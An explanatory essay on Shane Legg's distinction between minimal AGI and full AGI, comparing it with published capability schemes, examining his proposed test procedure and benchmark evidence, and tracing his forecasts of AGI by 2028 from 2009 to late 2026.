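# Shane Legg's distinction between minimal AGI and full AGI

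## What Legg means by minimal AGI and full AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the broad, flexible competence of human minds. Researchers disagree about how much competence that takes, so two people who predict AGI in different years may have different machines in mind. Shane Legg, cofounder and Chief AGI Scientist of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, distinguishes two levels. *Minimal AGI* is an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. *Full AGI* is an AI that can do everything that is possible with human cognition, including the feats of exceptional people. A cognitive task here is one that depends on thinking, perceiving, learning or communicating rather than bodily skill.

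Legg has talked about such machines for decades, since the subject was, in his words, on the "lunatic fringe". He explained the levels to the mathematician Hannah Fry in Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). Anyone who quotes his long-standing forecast of even odds by 2028 needs the distinction, because the forecast refers only to minimal AGI. His employer has also launched an institute to study what comes after AGI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

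### From a book title to a kind of machine

In about 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his coeditor Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Most AI at the time did one job, such as playing poker or turning text into speech. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends to ask for alternatives. Legg, who had worked for him earlier, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", as Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Goertzel thought the name lacked "a certain pizazz", as he told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), but it was the best suggestion he got. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper with Legg as last author, dates the exchange to 2001.

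Legg originally meant "AGI" as the name of a field of study. He wanted a phrase for the old ambition of building systems that could learn, reason, write poetry and do mathematics, and he included "general" because generality was the point. The description of AGI that Burnell and colleagues quote from the book mentions self-understanding, self-control and learning to solve new problems, but doesn't compare AGI with people. Then people online began to ask when AGI would arrive, and the term came to mean a kind of machine. Saying when such a machine will arrive requires a sharper definition than naming a field does. Legg told Fry that it was perhaps a mistake not to have defined the term.

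The meaning of "AGI" has kept changing. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser describes how the term went from being the label of a small, unfashionable research community to a claim that companies make about their products, and how many people now use it to mean something superhuman.

Legg and Goertzel learned some years later that Mark Gubrud had already used the term AGI in a 1997 paper on military technologies. Gubrud meant systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Legg considers this similar to his own definition, but Gubrud also required the systems to rival the human brain in complexity and speed. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg coauthored, rejects that requirement and argues that a definition should concern what a machine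 can do and leave open how it does it. Legg defines both minimal and full AGI by ability alone.

### Why the lower bar sits where it does

Minimal AGI, the lower of Legg's two levels, covers "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He argues that a lower bar would admit systems that still fail at things we expect of people, and it would feel odd to call them AGI. A much higher bar would exclude many people. We credit those people with general intelligence, so it would be inconsistent to deny that a machine with the same abilities has it.

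The argument is good, but it is weaker if "typically" refers to the median, the performance that half of people exceed. A machine would then have to reach the median on everything, which hardly any person does. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention. If people's scores on the ten were independent, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all of them. Real abilities tend to be correlated, but even if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only one person in eleven would do so. This bar would exclude most of the people Legg wants to include.

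The problem is smaller if "typically" refers to what nearly everyone can do. Legg leans toward this reading when he complains of systems that fail at things we would expect of "almost anybody", though elsewhere in the same conversation he speaks of measuring typical human performance, which sounds more like an average. The first, more lenient reading fits his reasons better. But most people would probably fail at least one of several thousand ordinary tasks, and in the test Legg proposes, a single confirmed failure disqualifies the machine. A minimal AGI would therefore have to be more reliable across the full range of tasks than any ordinary person.

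### What full AGI adds

Full AGI begins when an AI can cover "the full spectrum of what's possible with human cognition", including feats that some people achieve, such as inventing new theories in physics, composing great symphonies or writing great literature. Legg separates it from minimal AGI because a team that had built a machine with typical human abilities would know a way to produce those abilities, but would not yet know whether it had "all the recipes and algorithms" for an Einstein or a Mozart. Their abilities might depend on something further, although Legg doesn't claim that they do.

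AI has gained some extraordinary abilities before mastering all the ordinary ones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report with Legg as a coauthor, lists AI runs that produced a blow-up proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. The same report describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" for AGI. Their capability is uneven, meaning that they far exceed people at some tasks and fall short of them at others. Any full AGI is also a minimal AGI, because the full range of human cognition includes the ordinary part. A few extraordinary results are therefore not enough to show that an AI has reached either level.

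Legg roughly describes artificial superintelligence (ASI), the level beyond full AGI, as a general AI far beyond what human cognition can reach. He told Fry that he has tried several times to define ASI properly, but every attempt had "some sort of significant problems".

### A historical moment

Legg thinks of minimal AGI as the point in history at which we have to admit that some machines belong "in a similar category to our intelligence". Ten or twenty years ago, no AI came close. Many people instead define AGI by its consequences, such as rapid economic growth or a transformed society. Legg says that reaching minimal AGI need not revolutionise the world, since the typical person isn't going to find the successor to quantum theory either.

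That comparison probably understates the importance of minimal AGI. One more person of ordinary ability changes very little, but software can be copied perfectly, which Genewein and colleagues count among the main advantages of digital minds over biological ones. A million tireless agents could matter a great deal even if each had only ordinary ability. Morris and colleagues write that the level where they place Legg's definition "may precipitate rapid societal change". Legg also expects upheaval in office work as AI improves. But under his definition, whether a system is minimal AGI depends on what it can do, not on its economic effects, which may come sooner or later.

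### "Levels of AGI"

Legg's podcast definitions are informal, so it helps to compare them with the two written schemes he has put his name to. Morris and colleagues grade AI on generality and performance. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, and is rated either narrow or general. Performance is how well the system does compared with people, on levels from 0 (no AI) to 5. A general system earns a level by reaching its threshold on most cognitive tasks, and may do much better on some.

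| Level | Threshold | Where Legg's levels fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Too low for minimal AGI on everyday tasks |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Morris and colleagues place Legg's older definition of AGI here |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Above minimal AGI, below full AGI |
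| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Still below full AGI |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | Beyond full AGI; the paper's name for a general system here is ASI |

The older definition in the second row describes a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is effectively minimal AGI. Morris and colleagues complain that it is vague about which tasks and which people count.

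Their own answer on tasks is looser than Legg's. They ask for "most" tasks without setting a percentage, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100, since individual people are generally intelligent despite having gaps in their abilities. The scheme has only the word "general" to describe a system's breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for judging AI agents, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised it for this in 2025 and proposed five degrees of generality instead. Under the scheme, a system that can do nine in ten ordinary tasks could count as general, as could one that can do all of them, but only the second could be minimal AGI.

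### Typical people, median humans and skilled adults

The written schemes differ from the podcast, and from each other, in which people they compare a system with. Morris and colleagues use only adults who have the relevant skill. For example, they judge a system's English writing against people who are literate and fluent in English. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with "Competent AGI", the second level in the table above, and their glossary expands "AGI" as "(Minimal) Artificial General Intelligence". So "typical people", "median human" and "skilled adults" seem to describe the same threshold.

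For everyday tasks, the median skilled adult is more or less the median human, because nearly every adult has the skill. Nearly every adult can learn a new card game from a friend's explanation, for example. Few adults, by contrast, can draft a merger contract.

| Comparison group | Learning a new card game | Drafting a merger contract |
|---|---|---|
| Typical people (Legg's minimal AGI) | The AI must manage it | No requirement, since most people can't do it |
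| Median human (Genewein and colleagues) | The AI must match the middle adult | The AI must match an adult with no legal training |
| Skilled adults (Morris and colleagues) | Almost the same bar as for the median human | The AI must match the middle lawyer among those who do such work |

The median adult could not draft a usable merger contract, so an AI could match that adult without drafting a usable one either. To match skilled adults, it would have to perform like a working corporate lawyer. Equating the median human with "Competent AGI" therefore works for ordinary skills but not for specialised ones, where Legg's minimal AGI requires only "Emerging" performance. How much this affects whether a system qualifies depends on the share of professional tasks among those tested, which none of these definitions specifies. Burnell and colleagues use a different comparison group, a representative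 sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which raises the standard slightly for schoolwork and hardly at all for corporate law.

The mismatch may matter less in practice. Legg expects AI to reach a professional level in fields such as coding and mathematics while it is still catching up on ordinary abilities, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. If they are right, minimal AGI will arrive when AI can handle ordinary tasks like the card game, and the definitions agree on those tasks.

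### No written level for full AGI

Neither scheme has a level that matches full AGI. In "Levels of AGI", full AGI falls between the top two levels, "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". "Virtuoso" is too low because one skilled adult in a hundred reaches it, and a physicist can be better than 99 in 100 colleagues without being Einstein's equal. "Superhuman" requires an AI to outperform every human, whereas a full AGI need only equal the best. The top profile in Burnell and colleagues, the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, is too low for the same reason as "Virtuoso". They concede that no practical sample of people is likely to contain the full range of human ability.

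*From AGI to ASI* leaves a much wider gap between the median human and ASI. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform large groups of experts. As an illustration, it should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists who spend ten years on a single problem, and should finish perhaps ten times faster. The specialists may use only the technology of 2010, so that they can't win by building an ASI first. The report has no name for any level between the median human and that group of specialists, so it has no term for full AGI. Genewein and colleagues do add that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. On the podcast, Legg set a higher threshold than that, with superintelligence starting only beyond what is possible for human cognition. "Superintelligence" in one of these works and "full AGI" in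 another may therefore refer to the same system.

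## How to judge whether a system has reached either level

Legg's procedure for deciding whether an AI is a minimal AGI starts with a fixed set of cognitive tasks, which he imagines numbering in the thousands, on which researchers have measured typical human performance. The AI attempts every task, and if it fails even one, it isn't a minimal AGI.

An AI that passes the battery of tests enters an adversarial phase. A team gets a month or two to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't. The team may look inside the system and probe it however it likes. One such task is enough to disqualify the AI. If the team finds none, Legg would accept that the AI counts as AGI for "most practical purposes", because its failures are so hard to find.

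The battery alone wouldn't be enough because, as Legg pointed out on Google DeepMind's podcast, a developer might build a system that does every task in a set and still can't do something basic that almost anybody can. The team in the adversarial phase can invent tasks after the developer has finished the system, such as a new card game.

A search that finds no failures is still weaker evidence than a failure. If testers drew 3,000 tasks at random from everything people can typically do, and the AI passed them all, they could be 95% confident that it fails fewer than one in 1,000 such tasks. Good testers aim at suspected weak spots, so a clean result from them should count for more, though it is hard to say how much. The two-month time limit is a bigger problem. Legg sees current AI as weak at learning new skills over a long period, as people do when they start a job, and two months is too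 short to test learning that takes a year.

### What the procedure leaves open

Legg doesn't say exactly which tasks are cognitive. He expects plumbing to stay beyond robots for some time even if AI advances quickly in a "purely cognitive sense", so fitting a pipe presumably doesn't count as cognitive, though working out from a video why the pipe leaks presumably does. Driving is harder to classify because the thinking and the movement are difficult to separate.

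He also doesn't specify whose performance counts as typical, and published comparisons often use people who aren't typical. Some tests compare AI with contest programmers or with the best few of a group of volunteers. Even a broad sample can produce a demanding standard. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known series of puzzle tests for AI, recruited about 500 members of the public to play its latest games. Its human baseline for each game level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level, so it excludes everyone who didn't finish.

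How often must the AI succeed? Suppose the battery has 5,000 tasks and a system has a 99.9% chance of passing each one. As an illustration, assume that the tasks are independent, so that failing one tells us nothing about the next. The system's chance of passing them all is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or 0.7%. To have even odds, it could fail only about one task in 7,200. The rule on repeated attempts changes the result enormously:

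| Rule for each task | Chance of passing all 5,000 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.7% |
| Two attempts, one success is enough | 99.5% |
| Three attempts, all must succeed | About 1 in 3 million |

Allowing this system a second attempt helps it more than making it ten times as reliable, which would raise its chance of succeeding on a single attempt to only 61%. In practice, a retry would help less than the table shows, because a model that misreads a diagram once will probably misread it again.

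### Could a person pass?

A person would struggle to pass every task too. If 90% of people can do each of 50 tasks, and we again assume for illustration that the tasks are independent, a person's chance of passing all of them is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. The true figure would be higher because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. It could reach 90% only if the same tenth of the population failed every task.

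Legg probably doesn't mean the test literally, because read that way it demands more than any typical person can do. He describes minimal AGI as the point where an AI no longer fails in ways "that we would find surprising" in a person. Nobody is surprised when a person fails one task out of 50, if a tenth of people can't do that task. There would also be little reason to measure typical human performance on each task if the AI had to pass them all. A more sensible version would group the tasks by kind and compare success rates. Where people succeed 90% of the time, the AI would need to succeed about 90% of the time, with some margin for luck.

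This version is still strict, since hardly anyone reaches the typical level on everything. The strictness is defensible for a machine because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, whereas a clerk who can't read a map usually has a colleague who can.

### Tools and scaffolding

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffolding, feeds it information, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers. Legg's definition concerns an "artificial agent", which suggests judging the model and its harness together, but he doesn't say which harnesses a fair test would allow.

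The choice of harness can decide the result. ARC Prize's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carried forward only the notes it saved, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning state between requests. These were its best scores with each harness and came at different effort settings, but Astra scored far higher with the second harness at every setting.

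ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. But a person playing a game doesn't lose their train of thought between moves, so the higher score seems the fairer comparison with people. A harness written for one game would be less fair, since some of the intelligence would be the programmer's. A reasonable rule for Legg's test would be to use the same harness for the whole battery.

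With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. It cautions that mastering the benchmark doesn't prove a system is AGI, and it doesn't claim that Astra is. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of real life. In Legg's terms, Astra's result makes it much harder for an adversarial team to disqualify an AI with an unfamiliar game, but the team could still try any other kind of task.

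### Learning on the job

In December 2025 Legg named three weaknesses of AI: continual learning, reasoning about the objects in a scene, and counting the edges that meet at a point in a diagram. He saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing any of them.

Over short periods, the best models now learn about as well as strong human players. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 20 new text games with odd hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Each player tried a game five or ten times and could use what they learned on earlier tries.

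| Player | Peak score | Average score | Gain from early to late tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Best person | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Mean of the best five people | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people reached higher peak scores than any AI, but the typical player matters more for minimal AGI. Because they chose the top five players by peak score, the mean peak score of all their players can't be above 75.1, and both models scored higher than that.

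Ten tries at a game is far less experience than a year in a job, though, and the results get worse for AI as the experience gets longer. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) tested agents that control a body. One practice task raised their success on harder tasks from 8–10% to 28–40%, but practising on more tasks, up to six, brought no steady improvement. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that in long programming contests, human contestants kept improving for days after the AI agents had levelled off, and the ten best people eventually overtook the agents. Those contestants are far from typical, and the agents used models older than Astra, so this comparison alone wouldn't disqualify a current system.

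Part of the difficulty may be how agents store what they learn. Legg suggested that an AI might first keep new information in something like an episodic memory and later train it into the underlying model. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) compared these two kinds of learning in *Continual-ARC*. They gave systems 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, with each rule appearing eight times on new grids. Wrong answers and extra examples used up a feedback budget. Afterwards, they froze each system and measured how much less feedback it needed than a version that had kept nothing.

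GLM-5.3 Flash, which saved notes and programs with expert guidance, needed 74% less on new puzzles with familiar rules. On unfamiliar rules it needed only 7% less, which could have been chance. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose weights the researchers updated as it went along, needed 57% less on familiar rules and 29% less on unfamiliar ones. So the notes helped mainly when the rules were familiar, while training also helped with new ones. This fits Legg's suggestion, but Qwen didn't have to teach itself, because it learned by imitating GLM, which had expert guidance. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026.

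Notes can also preserve mistakes. For *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested earlier models on work such as querying an unfamiliar database. Agents often held on to wrong early beliefs despite feedback, and keeping the full history worked better than dedicated memory systems. In one of Li and colleagues' games, an agent wrote itself a rule after a failed attempt, and the rule excluded a combination that would have worked.

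*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) reports much lower scores, with the best agent completing 47.7% of the levels and only 23.3% of the full five-level tasks. These scores are weak evidence about minimal AGI because the tasks are professional work, such as maintaining the design of a processor core, which most people couldn't do at all. To pass a level, an agent must also satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items, and failing one level forfeits the rest.

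An adversarial team is therefore still most likely to find a weakness in continual learning. The team could give an agent and several new employees the same unfamiliar office job and compare their performance after a few months. Current agents would probably fall behind, although most of the evidence for this comes from models weaker than today's best.

### Scenes and diagrams

Legg's visual examples are much easier to test. In one, a blue car looks smaller than a red car because it is further away, and the AI has to say which is really bigger. In the other, the AI has to count the lines coming out of one node in a network, which people do by shifting their attention from point to point.

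ARC-AGI-3 provides only indirect evidence on whether a model can understand perspective or count crossing lines in a hand-drawn diagram. Astra kept accurate notes of where objects were, how they interacted and which controls moved them, so it can keep track of many parts of a scene. But the games use flat grids without perspective, and playing them well doesn't show that a model can count crossing lines. An adversarial team could settle both questions in an afternoon with new photographs and drawings.

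Legg doesn't think any system has passed. In September 2026, after Astra's release, he called it premature to declare that AGI had arrived, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report.

### Full AGI has no test

Legg didn't propose a test for full AGI on the podcast, and his procedure for minimal AGI doesn't extend to it easily. A test battery needs a measured human standard, but only one person came up with general relativity, and every current model has been trained on text about it. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1915 and see whether it derived the theory, but that would test a single feat. An adversarial team's job would be too easy, because the team could point to any great novel and say that the AI had written nothing as good, and the developer could hardly prove otherwise.

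Open problems in mathematics make a better test, because nobody has written down the answers and a computer can check a proof. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

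Such feats count towards full AGI only if one system can do them all. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, for example, came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) uses this case to warn against crediting one system with what several have done. A developer could connect several models through one harness and present them as a single agent, which seems fair. But the combined agent would still lack any ordinary ability that none of its parts has.

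### Exceptional feats before ordinary competence

These proofs are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI will reach the two levels in order. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. But AI has already solved problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, even though Legg says it still can't do everything that ordinary people can.

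If we listed every human cognitive ability with the date AI acquires it, minimal AGI would arrive on the latest date among the abilities people typically have, and full AGI on the latest date on the whole list. Full AGI therefore can't come first, even if AI acquires some exceptional abilities early. But the two can arrive together. If AI could compose, theorise and prove theorems as well as anyone by 2029, but couldn't learn an ordinary job through experience until 2031, it would reach both levels in 2031.

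The interval of three to six years is harder to defend. Legg separated the levels because developers might know how to produce ordinary abilities without knowing how to produce extraordinary ones. But they seem to have produced extraordinary ability in mathematics while systems still lacked some ordinary abilities in other areas. Mathematics may be a special case, since a system can practise against a proof checker and nothing comparable exists for novels. If mathematics isn't a special case, full AGI could follow minimal AGI much sooner than Legg expects.

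Legg's remarks on uneven capability answer much of the objection. He expected mathematics to run ahead of ordinary abilities, and he warned against placing AI on a single dimension. He didn't say that AI might settle the most famous problem in mathematics before it became a minimal AGI, and the names "minimal" and "full" make that sound impossible because they suggest successive stages. The levels are more like two checklists, and AI has been meeting items on both at once.

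## How to read Legg's forecast, from 2009 to November 2026

To score a forecast, we need to know its event, deadline and probability. On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. He had named the same year for so long that Hannah Fry called him "incredibly consistent". But the event he was predicting was much vaguer in 2009 than it is now, "by 2028" can mean either of two deadlines a year apart, and he raised the probability to 65% in November 2026.

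By raising his probability from 50% to 65%, Legg risks a worse score if minimal AGI doesn't arrive in time. One common scoring rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens in time and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 50% forecast, like Legg's old one, scores 0.25 whatever happens. His 65% forecast will score about 0.12 if minimal AGI arrives in time and 0.42 if it doesn't.

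### Where 2028 came from

Legg first put numbers on his uncertainty at the end of 2009, in his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He wrote that for ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI" in 2025, which was still his mode, or single most likely year. His mean, the average of all possible dates weighted by probability, was 2028, because he saw a substantial chance that AGI would arrive in the 2030s. He was 90% confident of a date between 2018 and 2036. The 2028 date was originally just this average, and Legg attached even odds to it only later.

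Legg expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10^18 calculations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, so he thought hardware was unlikely to delay AGI. For him, the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would help them search and make less efficient algorithms practical. He was also encouraged by neuroscience, since the brain seemed to learn from rewards in ways that AI researchers already understood. He called the cortex the "really tough nut to crack", but guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something that could perform its role.

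In *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, the blogger Al Fin (2009) objected that human intelligence isn't algorithmic, so researchers looking for algorithms had no working example to copy and would probably take longer than Legg thought. This objection looks much weaker now, because AI has advanced a great deal through algorithms, whether or not human intelligence is algorithmic.

Carl Shulman raised a better objection in the comments under Legg's post. He asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window if other people with similar knowledge expected very different dates. Legg answered that very few people followed both neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he admitted that his sample was probably biased. His later figures suggest that Shulman was right about the window. In a 2011 questionnaire, Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance by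 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Those figures leave much more room for a late arrival than his 2009 range.

The dates for two of his shorter-range predictions have passed. Frontier, the first publicly ranked supercomputer to reach 10^18 calculations per second, did so in 2022, two years later than he expected. At the end of 2011 he also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that would learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language and solve simple new problems. DeepMind's Gato, which used a single network to handle text, images, video games and a robot arm, appeared in 2022, but it didn't process sound. These were good forecasts for their time, but an error of two or three years could push AGI past 2028.

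### The reasons he gave later

In February 2022 Legg was less exact about the year, saying he had always felt there was "about a 50-50 chance" of AGI "somewhere around 2030-ish", according to *DeepMind* (2022), a set of excerpts from the company's podcast. He added that if AGI didn't come within a decade, it might take "three decades or so". He seems to have thought that current methods would either lead to AGI fairly soon or run into a serious obstacle.

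In the 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg how he had arrived at such an early date before the recent boom in AI. Legg traced it to about 2001, when he read Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil convinced him that computing power and the world's supply of data would grow exponentially for decades. This would make algorithms that could use them more valuable, so researchers would look for such algorithms and probably find them. Better algorithms would make data and computing power more valuable, which would attract more investment. Legg worked out that during the 2020s, developers should be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected "big things" to follow.

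By 2023 he thought this first step had happened. He still saw gaps, such as the lack of anything like episodic memory, and he thought real creativity would require models to search through possibilities as well as imitate their data. But he thought all the problems looked solvable with some years of research. He said he wouldn't be surprised if AGI arrived after 2028, because research often runs into unexpected problems.

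This is a much better argument for rapid progress in the 2020s than for any particular year, because it can't be used to work out how long the remaining problems will take. Legg's estimate of that has always been a judgement. In December 2025 he said that minimal AGI might take one year or five, and guessed "about two or so".

| When | Event | Date and probability |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009, blog | "Roughly human level AGI" | Mode 2025, mean 2028; 90% between 2018 and 2036 |
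| 2011, questionnaire | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| End of 2011, blog | Human-level AGI | Mode 2025, mean 2028 |
| February 2022, podcast | AGI | About 50% "around 2030-ish" |
| 2023, to Patel | A machine that can do the cognitive things people typically can | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025, podcast | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| September 2026, *Financial Times* | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
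| 25 November 2026, posts on X | Minimal AGI | Over 50%, then 65%, "before 2028" |

Legg kept the number at 50% as the deadline approached, which means he had become considerably more optimistic about the time that remained. At the end of 2011 he described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. If the curve starts on the day he wrote, its median falls around the beginning of 2027. If he had kept this curve and only ruled out the years that passed without AGI, his forecast in September 2026 would have been just under 30% for AGI by the end of 2028, rather than the 50% he gave.

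### Did the event stay the same?

From 2023 onwards, Legg's forecast more or less referred to minimal AGI. Without using that term, he described to Patel a machine that could do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do, possibly more", and outlined much the same two-stage test.

The earlier event is harder to specify. In his 2008 thesis, Legg tried to define intelligence mathematically as the ability to perform well across an enormous range of possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. But an environment's simplicity depends on the reference computer used to measure it, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use. As he explained to Patel, this left a free parameter in the definition, and he came to think that human intelligence in a human-like environment was the natural way to fix it. The thesis measure also didn't set a score that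 would count as AGI. In 2011 he called "human level" a "rather vague term" and said that a human-level machine would no doubt be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others.

In 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Legg of moving the goalposts. Legg had just written on X that by AGI he meant "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. Marcus thought this was far less ambitious than a definition he had put to Legg about 18 months earlier, "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Marcus said nobody had found the earlier definition controversial.

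The two wordings differ, especially on reliability. Marcus pointed out that people are bad at arithmetic with long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator that was only better than the average person. He also recalled offering Elon Musk a bet on AGI in which two of the five tests required things that untrained people can't do. A machine could therefore meet Legg's definition and still fall short of what Marcus had in mind.

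That is a reason to want a more capable machine, but it doesn't show that Legg changed his forecast. The more demanding definition was Marcus's, and the lack of a dispute over it is weak evidence that Legg had been forecasting the same thing since 2009. Legg's early wording was no stricter than his later wording, and if anything he now requires more breadth. In 2011 he expected a human-level machine to be worse than people at some things, whereas a minimal AGI can't fall short at anything people typically do. Even in the 2023 post, the requirement was only "virtually all" tasks.

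Readers can still mistake which level of AGI the forecast is about, because summaries often leave it out. In *The transformative potential of AGI*, Legg and Anderson (2023) discussed at a TED conference when AGI might arrive. TED's description mentions only "human-like intelligence", which could mean either level. 凤凰网's account of the *Financial Times* interview correctly ties the 50% to minimal AGI, but it also gives DeepMind's definition of AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, which sounds more like full AGI. Anyone who applied the 50% to that definition would credit Legg with a far bolder forecast than he made.

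### "By 2028" and "before 2028"

A report promised by Friday may arrive on Friday. By the same logic, something predicted "by 2028" may happen as late as 31 December 2028. But many people use the phrase to mean that it will have happened by the time 2028 begins.

Legg's remarks before November 2026 support two readings of his deadline, the end of 2028 and the end of 2027. In 2023 he joked to Patel that people would wait until 2029 and then tell him he had been wrong, which makes sense only if he had all of 2028 to be right. But in December 2025 he guessed it would take "about two or so" years, which points to the end of 2027. The joke is better evidence, since "about two or so" could easily mean three. His posts of November 2026 are much clearer, because "before 2028" can only mean by the end of 2027.

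The size of his November revision depends on which deadline he meant in September. This illustration assumes that minimal AGI has the same chance of arriving on any day, provided it hasn't arrived already. A 50% forecast in September then implied a chance of 1 − 0.5^(401/D) for the 401 days from 25 November 2026 to the end of 2027, where D is the number of days from the *Financial Times* interview to the deadline. The interview appeared around 17 September 2026, so D is 836 if the deadline was the end of 2028 and 470 if it was the end of 2027.

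| What "by 2028" meant in September | Implied chance, 25 November 2026 to end of 2027 | Chance Legg gave in November |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 28% | 65% |
| By the start of 2028 | 45% | 65% |

On the first reading, Legg more than doubled his probability in ten weeks, and the daily chance of arrival roughly tripled. On the second reading, he revised his probability moderately, and the daily chance rose by just over 75%.

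The assumption of a constant chance is probably wrong. If developers are fixing the remaining weaknesses one at a time, minimal AGI should be more likely late in the period than early. The first figure would then be below 28%, because more of the probability would fall in 2028, and the second would be between 45% and 50%. The two readings would therefore differ even more.

Many forecasters give probabilities for the end of 2028, while Legg's 65% is for the end of 2027. The same arithmetic can convert his forecast to the later date. If the daily chance stayed constant, his probability would be about 87% by the end of 2028, and his median forecast would fall in August 2027.

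### When Legg expects full AGI

Legg has been much less precise about full AGI. In December 2025 he told Fry that it would come "three, four, five, six years later" than minimal AGI, and agreed that this would be within a decade, which means by December 2035 if counted from the conversation.

| If minimal AGI arrives in | Full AGI arrives in |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 2030–2033 |
| 2028 | 2031–2034 |

Both ranges fit within the decade. The two statements conflict only if minimal AGI takes about as long as Legg allowed. He said it might take five years, which would be December 2030, and six more years would run to the end of 2036.

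He didn't give a probability for the interval or for the decade, so these dates are expectations that nobody can score like the 2028 forecast. His 65% forecast for minimal AGI implies a 65% chance of full AGI by the end of 2033 only if he is certain that the gap will be no longer than six years. If he were 80% sure of that, the forecast would imply only that full AGI has at least a 52% chance by then.

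Legg's reasons for expecting machines to exceed typical human ability are stronger than his reasons for the interval between minimal and full AGI. He compared the brain with a data centre. The brain runs on about 20 watts, its neurons fire a hundred or two hundred times a second, and their signals travel at about 30 metres per second. A data centre can use 200 megawatts, run at 10 billion cycles per second and send signals at the speed of light. Each of these advantages is a factor of ten million or more, so Legg sees no reason for human intelligence to be the upper limit. This is a persuasive argument about what machines will eventually be able to do. But the hardware advantage already exists and AI still lacks some ordinary abilities, so the comparison doesn't show whether the interval will be three years or thirty.

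In 2011 Legg was more cautious about how quickly AI would progress after reaching human level. He expected the people who understood a human-level machine to scale it up well past that level before it began to improve itself. After that, he said, progress "could be very fast, could be impossible", since even the best algorithms might gain less and less from extra computing power.

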